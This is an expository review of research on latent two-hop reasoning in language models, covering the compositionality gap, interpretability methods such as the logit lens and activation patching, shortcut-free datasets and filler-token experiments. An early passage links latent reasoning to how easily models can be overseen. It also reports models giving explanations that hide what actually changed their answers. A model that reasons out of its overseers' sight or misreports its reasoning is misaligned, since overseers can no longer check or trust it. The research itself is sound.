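# Latent Two-Hop Reasoning in Language Models: Behavioral Failures and Internal Evidence

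## Two-hop questions and how a transformer might answer them

A two-hop question depends on two facts, the second of which is about the answer to the first. For example, "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" should continue with "Yoko Ono", because John Lennon performed *Imagine* and he married Yoko Ono. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, often complete "The performer of *Imagine* is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but still get the combined question wrong.

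A model can answer the combined question in two ways. It can first write "the performer is John Lennon" and then answer, which is a chain of thought. Or it can answer at once, so any combining of facts has to happen inside the network. This is called latent reasoning, and it is harder to study because it doesn't appear in the model's output.

The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which represents a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity. A two-hop question joins two facts, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). Here e1 is *Imagine*, the entity named in the question, e2 is John Lennon, and e3 is Yoko Ono, the answer. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. Each step from one entity to the next is a hop. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the same structure as nested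 functions. If f takes a song to its performer and g takes a person to their spouse, the answer for a song x is g(f(x)).

*Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans) notes that models that write out their reasoning may be easier to oversee. It adds that two-hop reasoning is so basic that a fundamental inability to do it without writing out the steps would imply that models need written steps for many complex tasks. However, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a good deal of evidence that written steps often do not show what a model is really computing. For example, models have changed their answers because the multiple-choice options were reordered, then given logical-sounding explanations that did not mention the reordering.

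### What happens between the question and the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. For each position, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates in a fixed series of layers. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers.

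A layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the sum of the first two terms. The hidden state after any layer is therefore a running total: the vector for the original token plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those probabilities.

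Attention, the first of the two additions, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of their contents based on those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often retrieving factual knowledge, so a fact such as Lennon's marriage is probably stored mostly in the MLP weights of certain layers. This division is rough, since Biran and colleagues found cases in which an attention update, not an MLP, first made the model's eventual output the top candidate.

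A model might use these parts to get to Yoko Ono, working mainly at two positions: the last token of "Imagine" and the closing "is". At "Imagine", attention can bring in the relation from the earlier words "the performer of", and an MLP in an early layer can add a representation of John Lennon. Attention in a middle layer then carries this representation to "is", where a later MLP turns "Lennon" and "spouse" into "Yoko Ono".

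The sketch has a weakness because the layers run only once, from first to last. What layer 20 adds can feed layer 21 at the same position or later ones, but it can never feed layer 10. Suppose that only layer 10 stores whom Lennon married, and that in the two-hop question "Lennon" first forms at layer 20. The model can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", since the name is in the input and passes through every layer. In the two-hop question, the name forms ten layers after the only layer that could use it. To answer, the model would need a second copy of the marriage fact in a later layer, or would need to form "Lennon" earlier. So a model can answer both single questions and still lack one of the facts in the layers where the two-hop question requires it. Whether real failures happen this way is an empirical question, and Biran and colleagues are the best-known proponents of the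 view that the bridge entity forms too late.

The model can avoid this obstacle by writing out the intermediate answer. Once it has written "John Lennon", those tokens enter the first layer as new positions, and every layer can process them. Pan and colleagues describe this as feeding the output back into the input, so that the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

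They also cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer of fixed depth cannot, without written steps, solve inherently serial problems in which the computation grows with the size of the input. The proof does not rule out answering two-hop questions, which take two lookups however long the sentence is. A network with 32 layers has room for two lookups in principle, so any failure must come from what training put into which layer.

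A model can also reach the right answer without going through Lennon. Texts that mention *Imagine* often mention Yoko Ono, so a model may have learned to go directly from one to the other, which researchers call a shortcut. The output looks the same either way, which is the main reason researchers examine the model's internals.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

The logit lens is the simplest tool. It takes a hidden state from partway through the network and applies the conversion that the model normally applies only after the last layer, which produces a ranking of tokens. If "John" ranks high at layer 15, that is a hint that the bridge entity has formed, but not proof, partly because the lens scores single tokens and many people are called John. The lens also tends to give hard-to-interpret results in early layers, where a hidden state may encode an entity in a form that the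 final conversion does not fit.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that gets around both problems by having a model describe the hidden state. The researcher writes a second prompt, for instance a list of names each followed by a short description, with a placeholder at the end. While the model runs on this prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study. If the model goes on to describe an English musician who was in the Beatles, the hidden state was evidently related to Lennon. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this method to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

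An acknowledged limitation of Patchscopes is that the layers that run after the insertion can add information that the hidden state did not hold. In a two-hop question, a hidden state that encodes only "performer of *Imagine*" might become "John Lennon" during the second run, and the researcher would then conclude that the model had identified the bridge entity at an earlier layer than it did. Patchscopes establishes only that any output about Lennon must start from the inserted state and facts in the model's own weights, because the second prompt contains nothing about *Imagine*.

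Patching, by contrast, changes the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of the network's internal values during one run with values from an earlier run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum sentence again, replacing one hidden state with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that hidden state was enough to change the answer.

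In the running example, a researcher might take a hidden state from "The spouse of the performer of Born to Run is" and insert it into the *Imagine* run. If the answer changes from Yoko Ono to Patti Scialfa, Bruce Springsteen's wife, the change is informative but doesn't establish that the inserted state carried "Springsteen". The state may have carried only the song's title, so a patch at a layer where the bridge entity has not yet formed could produce the same change. Researchers therefore try many layers and positions, and combine patching with one of the reading methods.

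They also need the combination because, more generally, information can be present in a hidden state without the model using it. The clearest demonstration, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), predates the work on two-hop questions. In that study, researchers trained some models in a setting where a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, could not help with the task. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the property from the models' hidden states. The probes succeeded about as well as they did on models for which the property was useful. Barez and colleagues warn that a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available information and causal use as settled in the literature. Khandelwal and Pavlick accept that this distinction also applies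 to the logit lens, and added an intervention to their own study.

Interventions can also be inconclusive. One can erase a piece of information from a hidden state and check whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the information probably mattered, as long as the erasure didn't damage anything else. If they don't, the information may still matter, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another path.

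### What a failure could mean

Suppose a model knows both facts about Lennon and answers "Cynthia" or "Paul McCartney". At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations.

The bleakest view is that the model cannot compose facts at all. Its correct two-hop answers would then all come from shortcuts or lucky guesses, and accuracy should collapse once a test excludes both, even if the model knows the two single facts. "John Lennon" could well still appear in the hidden states at the position of "Imagine", since the text up to that point is nearly a single-hop question about the song's performer. But the model would not use it to find the answer, so swapping Lennon for Springsteen inside the network should leave the answer unchanged. Refuting this view therefore requires showing that the answer depends on the bridge entity, not just that the entity can be decoded.

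A second possibility is that the model has a working procedure for composing facts, but the procedure breaks down at an identifiable point. Failures should then follow a pattern, and might be more common when the first hop takes more layers or when the second fact is available only in early layers. The hidden states for right and wrong answers should look alike up to some stage and differ after it. The most telling test is to change the faulty stage without supplying the answer, which should turn wrong answers into right ones. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a general version of this idea, in which a system may fail because it had too little computation before answering, like a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

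Alternatively, the model may have several routes to an answer, only some of which compose facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick distinguish compositional processing, which computes f(x) on the way to g(f(x)), from direct processing, which shows no detectable trace of f(x). If both occur in one model, accuracy should vary across kinds of question for reasons that have little to do with how well the model knows each fact. The bridge entity should be detectable for some correct answers and not for others, and patching it should change the answer only where it is detectable. Routes can also interfere with each other. Millière and Rathkopf cite small transformers trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). These had already formed a general method, but memorized answers kept causing errors until a later phase of training removed the memorized answers. A language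 model could likewise reach Yoko Ono by composing facts, yet give a different answer because of a stronger association.

The last two possibilities can both be true, since one of several routes may break down. Average accuracy alone cannot distinguish between any of the possibilities. A score of 30 percent could come from a model that never composes but has good shortcuts, from a procedure that fails 70 percent of the time, or from a mixture.

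### What it would mean to say that a model can do this

All this relies on an old distinction from the study of minds between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). Performance can fall short of competence when something unrelated to the knowledge interferes. Babies drop their toys as if they had no notion of gravity, yet they look longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface. Psychologists conclude that babies have the notion but lack the motor control. Further tests can also suggest that competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, which might only reflect the limits of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them sign language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the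 grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the capacity was missing.

Language models face obstacles of this kind too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that some base models, which have not been trained as assistants, cannot answer a psychological test in the required format even though they assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. Speaking of a model's "knowledge" may seem to assume what is in dispute, so Millière and Rathkopf define competence without that word, as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions.

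It is hard to say which conditions are ideal. Millière and Rathkopf count the lack of written steps among the obstacles that can hide a competence. That seems right if the question is whether a model can work out who married the performer of *Imagine*. It is less clear for latent reasoning, where the ability being tested is answering without writing out the steps. A model that succeeds only after writing "John Lennon" has shown that it can do two single hops in a row. A better counterpart to the puppet show would give the model more computation but no written words, though one could still object that the experimenter has altered the network and tested a different one.

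Saying that a model "can" compose facts could mean any of three claims, which differ in strength. A model can compose facts *sometimes* if it answers any question by way of the bridge entity. A handful of well-controlled cases would establish this and refute the view that models cannot compose. It can do so *reliably* if it succeeds on most of the questions for which it has both facts, so failures count as much as successes. It can do so *for new combinations* if it succeeds on pairs of facts that never occurred together in its training. This third sense is closest to what Millière and Rathkopf mean by competence. On their account, a model that had only memorized a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table. A general method would count as competence even if no human adds that way.

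One of these claims can be true of a model without another being true. A model might sometimes handle new combinations but be unreliable overall, or be very reliable about famous couples but fail with anyone else. Balesni and colleagues caution against both spurious successes, which come from memorization and shortcuts, and spurious failures, which come from artificial experiments unlike a model's normal training. Testing a model on celebrities risks spurious successes. Using invented people instead rules out memorized answers but risks spurious failures.

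## How often models know both facts but fail to combine them

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong may simply not know one of the facts. To set such cases aside, researchers also ask the model the two single-hop questions, and keep only the cases in which it answers both correctly. The compositionality gap is the share of these that it still gets wrong:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop right} \mid \text{both hops right})$$

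Suppose a model is asked 100 questions like the one about *Imagine*. It gets both single hops right for 60 of them, and the two-hop answer right for 36 of those 60. It succeeds on 60% of the questions for which it knows both facts, so the gap is 40%. The other 40 questions don't affect the gap, even if the model gets some of their two-hop answers right. A model can therefore have low accuracy and a small gap. If it knows both facts for only 10 of the 100 questions and answers 9 of those correctly, its gap is 10%.

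### Celebrities and GPT-3

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They wanted questions that combine facts a model had probably not seen together in training, so that it could not repeat a memorized answer. Each question in their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, starts from a famous person. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, count 8,693 questions in 17 categories in the dataset. In 14 of the categories, the bridge entity is the person's country of birth, and the question is about that country's capital, currency, latitude or name in Estonian, for example. In the other three, the bridge entity is the person's date of birth, and the question is about, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature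 that year.

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) lists wordings such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of" followed by a name. For John Lennon, the bridge entity is the United Kingdom and the answer is +44. Many texts give Lennon's birthplace and many give the British calling code, but there is rarely a reason for one text to give both.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on such questions. Larger models did better on both single-hop and two-hop questions, but their single-hop performance improved faster, and the gap did not decrease. Suppose, for example, that a small model knows both facts for 20 questions out of 100 and answers 12 of them correctly, while a large model knows both for 60 and answers 36. The gap is 40% for both models, so the large model gets three times as many two-hop questions right only because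 it knows more facts. Press and colleagues concluded that more powerful models memorize and recall more facts but do not get correspondingly better at this kind of composition.

*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) overstates the result by summarizing it as showing that the ability to reason does not depend on a model's size. The result concerns one family of models answering without written steps, and Press and colleagues also found that written steps narrow the gap.

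They also proposed self-ask, a more structured form of written reasoning in which the model writes a follow-up question and answers it, repeating this until it can give the final answer. For the running example, it might write "Who performed *Imagine*?", answer "John Lennon", and then write a question about whom Lennon married. Self-ask thus turns a two-hop question into two single-hop questions, which the model can already answer. According to the survey, it scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three multi-hop benchmarks. Since each follow-up is a complete question, a program can also send it to a search engine and insert the result, which improved accuracy further. Without the search engine, the model has only the knowledge it started with, so at least some of the failures without written steps were not due to missing facts.

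An average over Compositional Celebrities combines questions that are difficult in very different ways. Sodani, Moos and Mirman (2023), in *LLM Guided Inductive Inference for Solving Compositional Problems*, tested one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, on 100 questions from each of five categories. It got 95% right when asked for the currency of a celebrity's birthplace, but 28% when asked for the currency's symbol and 16% when asked for the rounded latitude. These figures are accuracies, not gaps, and they may include some answers with written steps, because Sodani and colleagues accepted any output that contained the right answer. Both currency categories require the same country as the bridge entity, so trouble identifying where people were born is unlikely to explain the low score on symbols. Sodani and colleagues report that the model found the name of the currency but not the symbol, and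 found the latitude but didn't round it. Many of its errors therefore came after it had connected the person to the country.

### Newer models and a shrinking gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and 18 tasks. Some tasks resemble the celebrity questions, such as finding the birth year of a song's artist. Others involve no facts about the world, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, or translating a word's opposite into Spanish. Their definition of the gap is slightly stricter than the one above. If a task allows two routes, such as finding the opposite first or translating first, an example counts only if the model gets the steps of both routes right.

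For Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples for which the model got every hop right had no correlation with the share for which it also got the composition right.

To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples from each of four tasks: the two just described that involve no facts about the world, going from a park to the capital of its country, and going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gaps, averaged over the four, were:

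| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The first two rows compare small and large models of one family. The gap shrinks with size, unlike in the GPT-3 results, but the improvement diminishes as models grow, and there was none between Llama 3 70B and the 405B model. Those two models also differ in training, because the 405B model had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests).

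The other two rows compare a model with a reasoning model of the same generation. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, in this case up to 2,000 tokens, so these rows don't measure latent reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 31% of the examples for which it got every hop right. Reasoning models should nearly close the gap if it came only from the difficulty of combining facts without writing, so the test may also be measuring something else.

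The prompts probably explain part of this. Press and colleagues asked full questions in English, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten solved examples, each just an input and an output, followed by a new input. One example might pair Mount Rainier National Park with Washington, D.C., and nothing in the prompt mentions countries or capitals. They left this information out deliberately, to avoid pushing the model towards working in two steps, but the model then has to infer the task from the examples. It could reasonably mistake a list of parks and capitals for a list of parks and nearby cities, and answer wrongly even though it knows the country and its capital. The task is easier to infer in the single-hop versions, which pair parks with countries.

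Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by adding a short instruction to each prompt, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size and with reasoning than it had without the instruction, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. They left out the 405B model because its output was harder to control, so it is unclear whether the gap would still have stopped shrinking beyond 70B. They also tried several prompt templates on Llama 3 3B and found no significant difference between them.

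The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, but they also differ in the models, the tasks and the amount of help in the prompt, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Khandelwal and Pavlick's averages also combine factual questions with arithmetic and vocabulary ones, so they don't establish that larger models got better at questions like the celebrity ones. Balesni and colleagues found some independent evidence for an effect of size. On two-hop questions about real entities, the difference in accuracy with and without chain of thought may be smaller in larger models.

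### The known facts change with the model

The gaps of different models are also hard to compare because each model's gap covers only the questions for which that model knows both facts. A larger model usually knows more facts, and the additional ones are likely to be more obscure.

Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20 questions about very famous people and answers 14 correctly, a gap of 30%. A large model knows both facts for the same 20 questions and answers 18 correctly. It also knows both facts for 40 questions about less famous people and answers 18 of those correctly. Its total is 36 out of 60, a gap of 40%. The large model has the larger gap even though it does better on the 20 questions for which both models know the facts.

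This weakens the conclusion that Press and colleagues drew from GPT-3. Their larger models may have become better at combining a given pair of facts while being tested on harder pairs. The same effect makes Khandelwal and Pavlick's result more convincing, because the gap narrowed even though the larger models probably had to combine more obscure facts.

Yang and colleagues say that comparing models on different sets of questions is misleading, so they use only questions for which every model in the comparison knows both facts. When these questions were also chosen to exclude shortcuts, larger models did better, but not by much. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. This method excludes questions about facts the weakest model doesn't know, so it reveals little about how the strongest model handles obscure facts.

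### A gap without any failure to combine

Even for a single model, the gap relies on the assumption that if the model answers a single-hop question correctly, it will also retrieve that fact during the two-hop question. This assumption may fail because the model guessed the single-hop answer, or because the wording of the single-hop question made the fact unusually easy to retrieve.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the chances that the model retrieves the first and second fact while it works on the two-hop question, given that it answered both single-hop questions correctly. Let c be the chance that it then combines them correctly. If these chances are independent, and the model has no other way to get the answer,

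$$\text{gap} = 1 - c \, r_1 r_2$$

Suppose a model always combines two facts once it has retrieved them, so c = 1, but retrieves each fact only 80% of the time. It succeeds on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions, which leaves a gap of 36%. In the earlier example with 60 questions, it would get about 38 right and 22 wrong, and all of the errors would be retrieval failures. The full 40% gap would appear if the model retrieved each fact about 77% of the time and always combined them, if it always retrieved them but combined them 60% of the time, or if it retrieved each fact 90% of the time and combined them 74% of the time. Only the product of the two retrieval rates and the combination rate can be calculated from the gap.

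The same doubt applies to the trend with model size. The Llama 3 models would show the same fall from 72% to 39% if all of them combined facts perfectly and the retrieval rate rose from 53% to 78%.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of the failure rate comes from models not reliably knowing the single facts. It used 79 historical facts, such as the year of the telephone's invention, and reworded the question about each one in several ways. A question that combined facts counted only if the model answered consistently and correctly across the rewordings for every fact it needed. This stricter check removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that the usual check would have accepted, depending on the model. But the failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so most of the failures remained.

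Unlike the other questions in this literature, theirs ask for comparisons, such as which of two events came first, so there is no bridge entity. The models could also write up to four sentences of reasoning. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about latent two-hop questions. Still, unreliable recall clearly doesn't explain all the failures. Three models that recalled the facts about equally well failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions about two events, although these figures are rough because there were only 17 to 25 questions per model.

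*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Some models reached 97% accuracy on single facts about a group of people, yet almost always failed on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" If the models had a 97% chance of recalling each fact when answering a two-hop question, unreliable recall would make them fail only about 6% of the time.

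Arguably, 97% is the wrong number to put into the formula. If a model stores the second fact only in layers that run before the bridge entity forms, r₂ could be close to zero even though the model passes every direct test. Whether to call this a failure to recall or a failure to combine is mostly a matter of definition. Either way, the model lacks something that latent reasoning requires, and rewording the single-hop questions would not reveal it.

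### How much depends on the wording

The wording of the two-hop question matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions. When the two-hop questions were rephrased, Qwen3-1.7B answered 14 correctly instead of 12, so its gap fell from 40% to 30%.

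Gemma-3-1B answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly with each phrasing, a gap of 45% both times. However, it answered only 9 correctly with both phrasings and 13 with at least one. The gap is therefore 35% if a question counts as solved when either phrasing works, and 55% if both must work. With 20 questions these numbers are very imprecise, but they suggest that a single phrasing is a poor test of what a model can do with a particular pair of facts.

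When the models failed this test, they typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that does this has evidently completed the first hop and failed later. It may not have retrieved the capital, or it may have treated the question as one about the country.

Yu and colleagues examined 251 apparent failures to combine facts and judged that in 70 of them the model's reasoning was largely right and the fault lay in the scoring or answer format. Format can also distort the check on single facts. Qwen2.5-7B passed only 14% of their single-fact checks before its training as an assistant, while the assistant version passed 90%. Llama-3-8B without such training passed none. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of knowledge, but the facts include the start of the French Revolution, and Llama-3-8B probably knew at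 least some of them. The prompt required a structured reply and let the model decline to answer, and models without assistant training may handle such prompts badly.

Researchers can also test whether models can combine facts at all by supplying the facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) did this with three recent models whose written reasoning was switched off. The models answered at least 94% of two-hop questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, compared with 37% to 64% when they had to recall known facts from memory. They can evidently combine two facts in a single forward pass, at least when both are in the prompt. But their success depends on the task, since the same models were right only 9% to 40% of the time when they had to name a point two steps away in an artificial network described in the prompt.

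All these confounds can make the gap larger than how often models actually fail to combine facts, whereas shortcuts make it smaller. Compositional Celebrities was supposed to prevent shortcuts, but Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of its questions, the celebrity and the answer appear together in at least one document in a public training corpus.

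## Testing without shortcuts, and how recent models score

Some shortcuts are less obvious than the one from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono. For example, Yang and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention both her and the United States, so a model could answer correctly without having learned when she was born.

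The model could also guess. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess for a model that hasn't worked out the year. Guesses like this can raise a score considerably. Suppose a test asks which currency is used in each of 100 celebrities' countries of birth, and 40 of them were born in the United States. A model that always answers "US dollar" gets 40% right. If it also knows all the single facts, its measured compositionality gap is 60%, but it should be 100% because the model never combines facts.

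### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, which excludes questions whose e1 and e3 might have appeared together in training. Developers rarely publish their training text, so the researchers checked public collections of text instead. They also removed questions that a model could guess or that gave away part of the answer.

Scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models correctly answered about 80% of the questions for which they knew both facts when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An average over both types would hide this difference.

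One plausible reason for the difference is that texts about a person often mention or imply a country, so a model may recall the country whenever it reads the name, while a birth year is one of many dates in a biography. Another is that a rough idea of the year is of little use. A model that places Johansson's birth in the early 1980s can't tell whether the Games were in Moscow or Los Angeles, but a rough idea of where someone comes from is often enough to identify the country.

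Excluding pairs that appear together is an imperfect filter. Two names that never share a document in the public collections may share one in a company's private training data, so some shortcuts can survive. The filter also removes questions that a model might have answered by combining facts. Many pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so the filter would exclude the running example even for a model that always goes through John Lennon. The remaining questions probably involve more obscure pairs than people usually ask about, which may make them harder.

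### Chains of numbers

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to link unrelated facts. A dataset from January 2026 links them through whole numbers. One of its questions is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Texts about Tesla probably rarely mention radon, so a model is unlikely to have learned to connect the two directly.

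Most of the questions start by asking for a number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number, a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives, or a piece of trivia like how many plays Shakespeare wrote. The number then leads to an element, to the state that joined the union in that position, or to the winner of an award such as a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains continue from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the award winner to a year or day of birth. A three-hop question can ask for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

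Each template has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The same limit applies to the numbers in the middle of a chain. The dataset also leaves out phrases that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so common that a model may convert it to Andrew Johnson as soon as it reads the phrase. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then take the model only one hop, although it appears to need two.

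Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Missing facts and badly worded questions can therefore explain very few of its failures when it answers without writing out its reasoning. These checks cover only this model. GPT-4, released in 2023, may well not know some of the facts, so its accuracy on the full questions can't be used to calculate its compositionality gap.

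The models had to give the answer immediately. In some runs, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt. These filler tokens give the network more positions to compute on but carry no information about the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

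GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions with whichever kind of prompt suited it best. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Scores have improved a lot since GPT-4, but not steadily, as Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are much higher than the 5% that Yang and colleagues reported for questions whose bridge entity is a year, although the bridge entities here are also numbers. The two tests used different models and different questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to progress. But many of the newer questions seem harder, because the model also has to add 1900 to the number before it can look up the award.

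The scores for two and three hops are roughly what one would expect if each additional hop had the same chance of success. Let p be the chance that a model gets from one fact to the next. Two hops require one such transition and three hops require two, so if the model knows the single facts,

$$P(\text{two hops right}) \approx p, \qquad P(\text{three hops right}) \approx p^2$$

With filler, Gemini 3 Pro has p = 0.60, which predicts 36% on three hops, close to the actual 34%. Without filler, p = 0.46 predicts 21%, and the actual score is 18%. On four hops with filler, the same calculation predicts 22%, but the model scored near chance. Four-hop questions use a different mixture of templates, which may explain some of the drop. A model may also run out of layers, or some other resource, after three hops.

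Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the researcher supplied the beginning of its reply, showed it 20 solved examples, and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the model's scores. The scores could also be too high if the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service relaying its responses didn't pass on. The researcher put the chance that this had substantially inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. That estimate seems reasonable because hidden reasoning should have helped with four hops too, and raising the limit of 20 tokens per response made little difference.

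The gap between two models can also depend heavily on which facts a test includes. On a set of questions restricted to more prominent facts, all about elements and the order in which states joined the union, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead from 29 percentage points to one. The researcher's tentative explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's drop is that the model is unusually good at recalling award winners, which this set leaves out.

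### What filler and repetition add

Filler tokens nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro's on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. With both methods, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of added text.

Scores with filler still measure latent reasoning, though the model has more computation than when it answers directly after the question. The experimenter chooses the 300 additional tokens and uses the same ones for every question. The model can't use them to write down "86", so any intermediate result has to stay in its hidden states. These scores may even be more relevant for judging what models can work out unseen, because real prompts usually contain plenty of text that isn't needed for any one step.

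Repeating the question can also make up for missing examples. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% without solved examples and 84.7% when the prompt contained the question five times. No one seems to know why repetition helps this much. One possible reason is that a transformer processes text from left to right. In the first copy of "the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died", the model processes "element" before it reaches "Tesla". When it processes "element" again in the second copy, the whole question is already in the preceding text.

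Filler tokens raise accuracy on some tasks and lower it on others. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) measured their effect on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. With 500 filler tokens, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. On difficult science questions, it rose by under 4 points from 89%. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points. Using a single filler setting can therefore underestimate a model on one task and overestimate it on another.

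### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao opened a prediction market on Manifold, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, on whether a large transformer could, by 2026, give the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The model was not allowed to write out any steps, and its training and prompt could not include a set of similar questions made for the purpose. The answer also had to be correct at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable token.

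Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released before the deadline, each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. Gemini 3 Pro's prompt included 20 solved examples, which the terms exclude, but Opus 4.5's prompt had none. The answers were sampled at temperature 1, which adds randomness, so a model that is right every time almost certainly gives the right answer the highest probability. Gao's prediction was therefore wrong for this question.

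But neither the uranium fact nor the Euler fact depends on the other, so the model can look them up in parallel and then add the numbers. The question therefore doesn't require two hops in the sense of the *Imagine* example. Gao also posed a harder question by asking for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Here the model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

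Larger sets of similar questions show the same contrast. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% when it had to add two facts and 36% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3%, though it hardly ever fails the added step when asked it as a single question. The harder set leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but this can't explain much of the fall, because the models did about as well on sums that included atomic numbers as on sums that didn't. The models have difficulty using a result they have just computed to look up something else.

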